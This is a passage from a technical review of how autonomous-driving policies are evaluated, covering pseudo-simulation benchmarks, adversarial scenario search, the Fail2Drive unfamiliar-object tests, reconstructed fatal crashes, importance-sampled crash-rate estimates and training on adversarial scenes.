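The final score is the first plan's score times the weighted average of the other plans' scores. Suppose the car ends up 10 cm from one rendered position and 40 cm from another, with no others nearby. Their weights are 0.95 and 0.45, or 68 and 32 per cent of the total. If the policy drives perfectly from the nearer position, scoring 1, and crashes from the other, scoring 0, the weighted average is 0.68. A first plan that scored 0.9 would then give a final score of 0.61.

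This exposes failures that the original version couldn't. On the public leaderboard in March 2026, DrivoR, the best camera-based entry, kept to its lane in 94.8 per cent of cases when it started from the recorded positions, but only 56.0 per cent when it started from the rendered ones. Some of the drop is unavoidable because a car that starts 2 m off centre needs time to return.

The approach approximates closed-loop driving with only one round of feedback. The car can also end up 2.5 m along the road from the nearest rendered position, so the second plan may start from a place the car wouldn't quite have reached. The benchmark doesn't penalize the policy for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in the recording. This prevents unfair penalties for passing a parked van, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it may hide real failures.

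LEAD and the method of Huang and colleagues were tested on Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with routes of about 150 m. Its designers choose the situations, such as merging or overtaking, so the test doesn't depend on how often they occur in a log. The surroundings respond to the policy, giving it continuous feedback. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap between good open-loop and poor closed-loop results chiefly to causal confusion, but a low score on such routes could equally come from compounding errors. Control over the situations comes with less realism, because the streets, images and drivers are all artificial.

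AlpaSim has realistic images and continuous feedback. It renders camera frames from scenes rebuilt from real recordings, according to Radiance Fields' *NVIDIA Unveils AlpaSim at CES*. Teams can compare their policies in it through NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026). In the challenge track that *Lao Siji* describes, however, other road users still replay the log, so a following car can hit the policy's car when it brakes, and a recorded driver can make room for a car that isn't there. The simulator comes with about 900 scenes, so a fault that occurs in one scene in 100,000 would have less than a 1 per cent chance of appearing.

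### Do the scores predict real driving?

Researchers usually validate one benchmark against another simulation. Cao and colleagues compared pseudo-simulation scores with nuPlan's closed-loop scores for 83 planners. Pseudo-simulation scores explained about 80 per cent of the variation in closed-loop scores, and scores for a single four-second plan explained about 70 per cent. Plain path error was almost unrelated to the closed-loop scores. The planners received exact maps and positions instead of images, so the result doesn't show whether scores on pseudo-simulation's rendered views predict how well camera-based planners drive.

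*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared the rankings of eight published methods on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The rank correlation was 0.90, whereas path error had no significant correlation with closed-loop driving. With only eight methods, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98, by a standard approximation. Aich and colleagues found that NAVSIM's score predicted driving less well in CARLA than it had in nuPlan. The two results are compatible if the score can separate very different published methods but less reliably separates variants of a single design, which developers compare most often.

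Much less of the evidence comes from physical vehicles. Aich and colleagues tested policies on small remote-controlled cars, including on a pedestrian plaza with uneven ground and people crossing. Their uncertainty-weighted error predicted the rate of successful trips well, but ordinary error in steering and speed predicted the driving score better on the longer outdoor routes. They leave tests on full-sized cars to future work.

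*Sim2Val* (2025) uses data from road tests of an autonomous car. The researchers selected events such as junctions, bends and stops, replayed the first two seconds of each and then simulated eight seconds of driving. Measures such as distance from the lane centre and from the nearest road user correlated highly between the real and simulated drives.

A correlation like this can make a small road test more informative. Let $\bar F_n$ be the average of some measure over n real drives, $\bar G_n$ its average in simulations of the same drives, and $\bar G_N$ its average over a much larger set of simulations. The combined estimate is

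$$\hat F=\bar F_n-\beta\,(\bar G_n-\bar G_N).$$

If the real drives happened to be easy, their simulations will also look easier than the larger set, and the second term corrects for that. With the best choice of β and enough simulations, the variance falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. NVIDIA reports reductions of up to 83 per cent with AlpaSim. A reduction of 83 per cent implies a correlation of at least 0.91, and means that each real drive adds as much precision as about six would without simulation.

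This is good evidence that simulation can reproduce ordinary driving over a few seconds. It isn't evidence that simulation can reproduce crashes, because a correlation can only be calculated for events that happen in both sets of drives. If a road test contains no collisions, its data can't show whether simulated collisions predict real ones.

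## Adversarial scenarios: what they reveal and what they prove

An adversarial scenario is a test situation that a person designs, or a program searches for, to make a driving policy fail. Most searches start from a scene in which nothing goes wrong and change it until the policy crashes. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) made a cloned policy crash in 69 of 80 simulated scenes, in at most four hours on one graphics processor. By comparison, an 80,000-hour driving log would contain about eight crashes.

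Crashes in adversarial scenarios prove that a policy can fail, and they often reveal how. We need further evidence to establish whether a competent driver would have avoided them and how often they would happen on real roads.

### Searching for a failure

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, give a general form that covers most search methods. Let τ be the recorded path of another road user and δ a change to it. The search looks for

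$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\delta}\;\big[w_{\text{adv}}\,R_{\text{adv}}(\delta;\pi)-w_{\text{real}}\,P_{\text{real}}(\delta)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tau+\delta\in\mathcal V .$$

$R_{\text{adv}}$ measures how close the policy π comes to crashing, and $P_{\text{real}}$ measures how far the changed path departs from normal driving. The set $\mathcal V$ contains only possible paths, so it excludes any that go through a building. One could change the road layout or the weather instead of the path.

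Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s on a motorway and a car in the next lane is travelling at 17 m/s. In the log, that car moves into the ego vehicle's lane when it is 30 m ahead. The gap closes by 8 m every second, so if the car moves over d seconds later, the gap is 30 − 8d metres. The policy takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². It loses 8 m before it brakes and 8²/(2 × 6) = 5.3 m while braking, so it needs a gap of 13.3 m to avoid a collision. A very quick driver who reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 6.4 m.

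| Delay | Gap at the cut-in | Policy | Very quick driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m | Safe | Safe |
| 2 s | 14 m | Safe by 0.7 m | Safe |
| 2.5 s | 10 m | Hits the car at 6.3 m/s | Safe |
| 3 s | 6 m | Hits the car at 8 m/s | Hits the car at 2.5 m/s |

A search that maximised the speed of impact would choose a delay of three seconds or more, at which even the quick driver can't stop in time. The informative failures have delays between about 2.1 and 2.9 seconds. If the other car starts 4 m closer, the same failures occur half a second earlier. A penalty for unusual driving pushes the search towards shorter delays, because drivers rarely cut in as close as the longer delays require.

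### Three ways to search

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) edits recordings of city driving. It picks a vehicle near the ego vehicle, changes that vehicle's acceleration and steering, and computes its new path with a simple model of a car. It also edits the recorded laser scans to match. It then runs the driving system, scores the planned path and uses the score to choose the next change. The most efficient version needed 75 attempts per scene.

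*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) describes a search for collisions within a traffic model trained on the nuScenes recordings. The model represents each road user's next six seconds as a short list of numbers. Changing the numbers produces different but mostly realistic motion, and the search penalizes improbable lists. Because the recordings contained no collisions, a strong penalty made collisions hard to produce. Rempe and colleagues therefore nearly removed the penalty for whichever car was closest to hitting the ego vehicle.

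Hanselmann and colleagues used gradients from a differentiable model of a car's motion to steer other cars towards the ego vehicle. To save time, they left out of the gradient calculation how the driving policy responds to changes in the other cars' paths. With the same computing budget, this search found collisions in 82.5 per cent of scenes, compared with 75.8 per cent when the calculation included the policy's response and 68.3 per cent for the best method without gradients.

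The table shows the percentage of scenes that ended in a collision before and after each search. NMP, PLT and P3 are learned systems that detect other road users, predict their movements and plan a path.

| Driving system | Search method | Ordinary scenes | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation network | Edited recordings | 20.4 | 25.2 |
| NMP | Edited recordings | 14.5 | 42.2 |
| PLT | Edited recordings | 12.1 | 31.6 |
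| P3 | Edited recordings | 8.5 | 32.0 |
| Rule-based planner | Learned traffic model | 1.2 | 27.4 |
| Imitation from a perfect map | Gradients | 17.5 | about 80 |
| Imitation from camera and laser | Gradients | 17.5 | about 80 |

The first five rows compare the same scenes with and without changes. The last two use a separate set of hand-written junction tests in dense traffic as the ordinary scenes. The first four rows come from an open-loop test, in which each system plans once and follows that plan for five seconds. A system that replanned might have avoided some of those crashes.

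The right-hand column shows the share of scenes in which the search found a crash, which is very different from the chance of crashing. If each random change to a scene had a 1 per cent chance of causing a collision, a program that tried 75 changes per scene would find a collision in 53 per cent of scenes.

The column also cannot be used to rank the systems, because each was tested on scenes built to defeat it. P3 crashed in 32.0 per cent of the scenes built against P3, but in only 14.0 per cent of those built against NMP and 6.8 per cent of those built against the plain imitation network. The last figure is lower than P3's crash rate in the unaltered recordings. Scenes that defeated an older policy may therefore be an easy test for a newer one.

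The searches are more useful for diagnosis. Rempe and colleagues grouped their crashes by angle of impact and found many head-on and rear collisions that no setting of the rule-based planner, which could not change lanes, could prevent. Hanselmann and colleagues found that their cloned policy failed to brake for a car that had stopped between two lanes, a situation an expert driver would handle easily. Cars seldom stopped there in the simulator's ordinary traffic, on which the policy had trained.

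### Newer generators

Recent methods often use diffusion models, which generate a path from noise in many small steps. A guidance term can push each step towards a collision. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) uses one model to plan for the ego vehicle and to control an attacking car in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. The attacking car can respond as the planner under test brakes or swerves.

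*Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) counts collisions by who caused them. A planner that kept a constant velocity caused a collision in 8.0 per cent of logged scenes and 17.3 per cent of adversarial ones. Collisions that were not its fault fell from 10.4 to 6.3 per cent. The total rose only from about 18 to 24 per cent, so a combined count would have hidden much of the change.

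ChatScene uses a language model to propose a dangerous situation in words, which software then turns into simulator code. *KG-ASG* (2026) also cites LLM-Attacker, which uses language models in closed-loop generation. *ScenePilot* (2026) compares ChatScene and several other generators on SafeBench, a set of tests in CARLA. One of its two main measures is how often the ego vehicle crashes, with a higher rate considered better. On its own, that measure also counts crashes that nobody could have avoided in a generator's favor.

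Video world models generate camera images as the policy drives. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one that can add uncommon animals or oversized objects that fleets rarely record. Painting an animal into the first frame often caused visual errors, because the model also follows a map of boxes for moving objects and the animal had no box. The developers adapted the model so an inserted object can move more naturally without a box.

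### Elephants and painted walls

In April 2026, news outlets reported that, in simulation, self-driving software had run over elephants and driven into walls painted to look like roads (e.g. Prada, 2026, *Why Researchers Are Making Self-Driving Cars Run Over Elephants*). The tests come from *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), which uses 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something unfamiliar. A rule-based expert with exact knowledge of the simulated world drove every route to check that it could be completed.

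The success rates of the seven learned policies tested fell by an average of 22.8 per cent of their original values. The table gives the percentage of successful drives for the four strongest policies and the expert.

| Policy | Familiar version | Unfamiliar version |
|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0 | 95.3 |

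Animals were not the main difficulty, although the elephants made the headlines. The animals appeared in tests that required the car to slow down or stop for something with an unfamiliar appearance, and the four policies' combined score for success and driving quality fell by only 7.2 per cent in those tests. Two of the policies tended to recognise animals with long, human-like legs, such as deer and zebras, but often missed pigs and crocodiles.

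The score fell by 53.6 per cent where the car had to do something rarely demonstrated in its training, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. With a wall across the road, all four policies went from a nearly perfect score to zero. The wall carried a picture of a road in four cases out of five, but the picture can't fully explain the failures, because PlanT 2.0 receives the positions of objects instead of images, and TransFuser++ has a laser scanner that measures the distance to the wall.

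Gerstenecker and colleagues also removed individual cues, as in the brake-light example of causal confusion. PlanT 2.0's score at a roadworks site fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the traffic cones, although the warning sign still blocked the lane and the policy received the sign's exact position. TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the sign. These policies had learned to change lanes for a familiar arrangement of objects rather than for an obstacle in their way. Because the route and traffic stayed the same, these failures are stronger evidence of a shortcut than a crash in a scene where those changed too.

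Prada writes about "self-driving cars", but the policies are research models in a simulator with artificial graphics. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation and consider robustness in CARLA necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads.

### Reconstructed fatal crashes

Police records are another source of dangerous situations missing from a fleet's logs. In the Waymo study *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017 and ran 91 simulations. In 52 of these, Waymo's software replaced the driver who had started the conflict and avoided every crash. In the other 39, it had to respond to a conflict someone else had started, and it failed to prevent about seven collisions. It made about four of these less severe, and in the other three or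 so, another vehicle still hit the car from behind.

According to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), 20 of the simulations involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and the software avoided the crash or reduced its severity in all of them.

These situations are plausible because they happened. However, police reports leave many details uncertain, and Scanlon and colleagues warn that a single simulation of each crash may not capture how much the software's performance varies. The records also cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they may not contain dangers that driving software creates, such as braking on an empty motorway after mistaking a shadow for a pedestrian.

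### Crashes that nobody could avoid

If three cars box in the ego vehicle and a fourth brakes in front of it, the resulting crash says little about the policy. A *solvability check* tests whether some other way of driving would have avoided the collision. Researchers have used several kinds:

- Wang and colleagues allowed only changes that left the human driver's recorded path free of collisions, so at least one safe path remained.
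- Rempe and colleagues ran a second search, this time for a path that would save the ego vehicle. It succeeded for 86.8 per cent of the rule-based planner's crashes. Collisions from behind were the hardest to solve.
- Hanselmann and colleagues let a rule-based expert drive each scene. It found no safe alternative in about 20 per cent of them.

These checks can count a scene as solvable when no driver with ordinary information could solve it. The second search is given the attacking car's future path, and the rule-based expert uses exact positions and speeds that a camera-based policy has to estimate. The expert can also fail in scenes where a better driver would succeed.

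*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic standard, a model of a sober human driver who is always watching the danger, although no real person is that consistent. In 16 conflicts from the reconstructed crashes, the model prevented 10 collisions and Waymo's software prevented 12. At least two crashes that the model did not prevent were therefore avoidable, so whether a crash counts as unavoidable depends on which driver is used as the standard.

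### Cars that nobody would drive like that

Nie and colleagues warn that searching only for collisions can produce cars that spin on the spot or make impossible turns to reach the ego vehicle. Searching within a learned traffic model reduces this problem. Rempe and colleagues compared their method, which uses such a model, with one that directly edits a single car's path. In scenes where both methods caused a crash, the attacking car's average acceleration was 0.98 m/s² with the traffic model and 2.00 m/s² with direct editing. The car left the road in 10.8 per cent of cases with the traffic model and 16.5 per cent with direct editing.

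Nie and colleagues train one generator that favours aggression and another that favours realism, then blend the two networks' weights. By adjusting the blend, a developer can move gradually from ordinary traffic to extreme attacks without retraining either network.

Hanselmann and colleagues accept that many of their scenes would be uncommon on real roads, because they were looking for rare situations. Looking for rare situations is reasonable when the aim is to find faults, but it doesn't help a developer decide which faults to fix first. Learned measures of realism are also flawed, because a model trained on careful drivers may rate a drunk driver's swerve as implausible even though such swerves kill people.

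### Turning crashes into a crash rate

Adversarial tests make dangerous events more common, so the share of tests that end in a crash is far higher than on real roads. *Importance sampling* corrects for this if the developer knows how much more common each event has become. Let P(x) be the probability of traffic situation x in normal driving and q(x) its probability in the test. If A stands for a crash, its normal probability is

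$$P(A)=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\big[\mathbf 1_A(x)\,W(x)\big],\qquad W(x)=\frac{P(x)}{q(x)},$$

where $\mathbf 1_A(x)$ is 1 if the test ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. A crash in a situation that the test made a thousand times more common counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs on one drive in 10,000, and the policy crashes in a tenth of these cut-ins and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is one per 100,000 drives. A developer runs 1,000 simulated drives, puts a cut-in in half of them, and records about 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 100,000. An equally precise estimate from ordinary simulated traffic would take about five million drives.

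The estimate is unbiased only if every situation in which the policy could crash has some chance of appearing in the test. Even then, a single test can give an estimate that is far off. If the policy also crashes in one in 200,000 drives without a cut-in, the 500 test drives without one will almost certainly contain no such crash, so the estimate will usually be a third too low. If one does occur, its weight is about 2, and the estimate becomes more than 100 times too high. These errors average out over many repetitions of the whole test, but a developer usually runs it once.

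In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic to make such tests efficient. Most simulated cars drive as people do in recorded traffic. At dangerous moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening car makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. Training rewards the network for making the estimated crash rate more precise rather than for causing crashes, and uses only the moments when a crash is possible.

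In the basic test, a simulated car drove 400 m on a two-lane highway. The car crashed in 0.32 per cent of tests with the trained traffic and in about one in six million with normal traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed. Estimating the crash rate with a 30 per cent margin of error took 190 million tests in normal traffic and 91,000 in trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer.

Crashes had become about 20,000 times more common, but the amount of testing needed fell by a smaller factor because the crashes had unequal weights, and a few heavily weighted ones can dominate an estimate. With equal weights, fewer than 10,000 tests would have been enough.

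Feng and colleagues also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two closed tracks, adding simulated vehicles to its sensor data as it drove. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. Normal traffic would have required more than 20 million tests for each track.

The method gives an unbiased estimate of the crash rate under its model of normal traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, and cut-ins cause all the crashes, the true crash rate is twice the estimate. The model varies the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road but not the weather, so the estimate excludes a policy's risk from hazards such as a flooded road. Importance sampling also can't weight a rare event, such as an elephant on a motorway, without an estimate of how often it happens.

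### Training on adversarial scenes

Adversarial scenes can also supply the dangerous examples that logs lack. A cloned policy needs a demonstration of how to respond in each scene, and the attacking car can make the human's recorded path a bad one to copy. Hanselmann and colleagues used their rule-based expert to demonstrate a safe response in about 300 solvable scenes. They kept a fifth of the scenes for testing and used the rest to fine-tune the policy that drives from a perfect map. The table gives the results as percentages.

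| Fine-tuning data | Collisions, held-out adversarial scenes | Collisions, hand-written junction tests | Route completed, junction tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 17.5 | 93.9 |
| Ordinary driving | 57.1 | 19.5 | 95.7 |
| Adversarial scenes | 28.6 | 6.1 | 91.9 |
| Both | 28.6 | 8.1 | 94.4 |

In the second row, more training on ordinary driving removed over 40 per cent of the crashes in the adversarial scenes but did not improve safety at the junctions. The attacking cars follow fixed paths aimed at the original policy, so a policy that drives slightly differently can miss them by luck. The junction tests are better evidence because nobody designed them to defeat this policy. Training on both kinds of data cut collisions there by more than half, and the car completed as much of its route as before.

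*CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) generates new attacks as the policy learns, rather than using a fixed set. It starts from 500 recorded Waymo scenes and trains the policy with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't need an expert's demonstrations. In each round, a prediction model generates paths for one opposing car. The program multiplies each path's probability by the chance that it would cause a collision, judging by the policy's recent drives, and uses the path with the highest product.

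Suppose the opposing car has three possible paths with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and collision chances of 0, 0.2 and 0.9. Multiplying each path's probability by its collision chance gives 0, 0.050 and 0.045. The program chooses the second path because it has the highest product; the third is more dangerous but much less likely. Zhang and colleagues report that the trained policy drove more safely on held-out scenes, both with replayed traffic and with attacks.

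Training a planner on dangerous scenes can make it drive worse in ordinary ones. When Rempe and colleagues adjusted their rule-based planner using both ordinary and difficult scenes, its collision rate fell from 68.6 to 51.4 per cent in difficult scenes but rose from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent in ordinary ones. They then gave the planner separate settings for dangerous moments and trained a network to decide when to use them. The collision rate returned to 4.6 per cent in ordinary scenes and was 54.3 per cent in difficult ones.

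Unsolvable scenes are especially harmful in training. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) reports that they make a policy complete its task less often in normal traffic, and argues for scenes that are difficult but solvable. Nie and colleagues limit the damage by starting with mild, infrequent attacks and gradually making them stronger and more frequent.

The loss can be avoided. Wang and colleagues retrained P3 on edited recordings. They used the human's original path as the correct answer because their constraints had kept that path safe. Collisions fell from 32.0 to 17.7 per cent in adversarial scenes and from 8.5 to 7.3 per cent in ordinary ones. Much of this gain didn't require adversarial scenes, since extra training on difficult real recordings had already reduced the rates to 21.1 and 7.0 per cent.

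It is harder to show that a policy has learned to handle danger in general. *Adv-BMT* (2025) tests its trained policies on 100 unaltered Waymo scenes and 100 collision scenes from its own generator, but not on another generator's attacks. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) examines other attacks and rare real events, but the real events are recordings converted for a simulator.

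*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) provides some of the clearest evidence of transfer. It adds different kinds of scenes to the training data of two planners, then tests the planners in NeuroNCAP, a separate closed-loop collision test with realistic images. The table gives the percentage of tests that ended in a collision.

| Added training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
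|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 37.5 |
| Written by rules | 17.9 | 34.3 |
| Adversarial, aimed at no particular planner | 19.1 | 38.8 |
| Adversarial, aimed at the planner being trained | 12.2 | 19.2 |

The rule-written scenes resembled two of NeuroNCAP's three categories but helped less than scenes aimed at the planner's weaknesses. The untargeted scenes used the human driver's recorded path as the correct answer, even though the driver had not reacted to the attack. They didn't help DiffusionDrive in closed loop, but they gave it the best results on an open-loop adversarial test.
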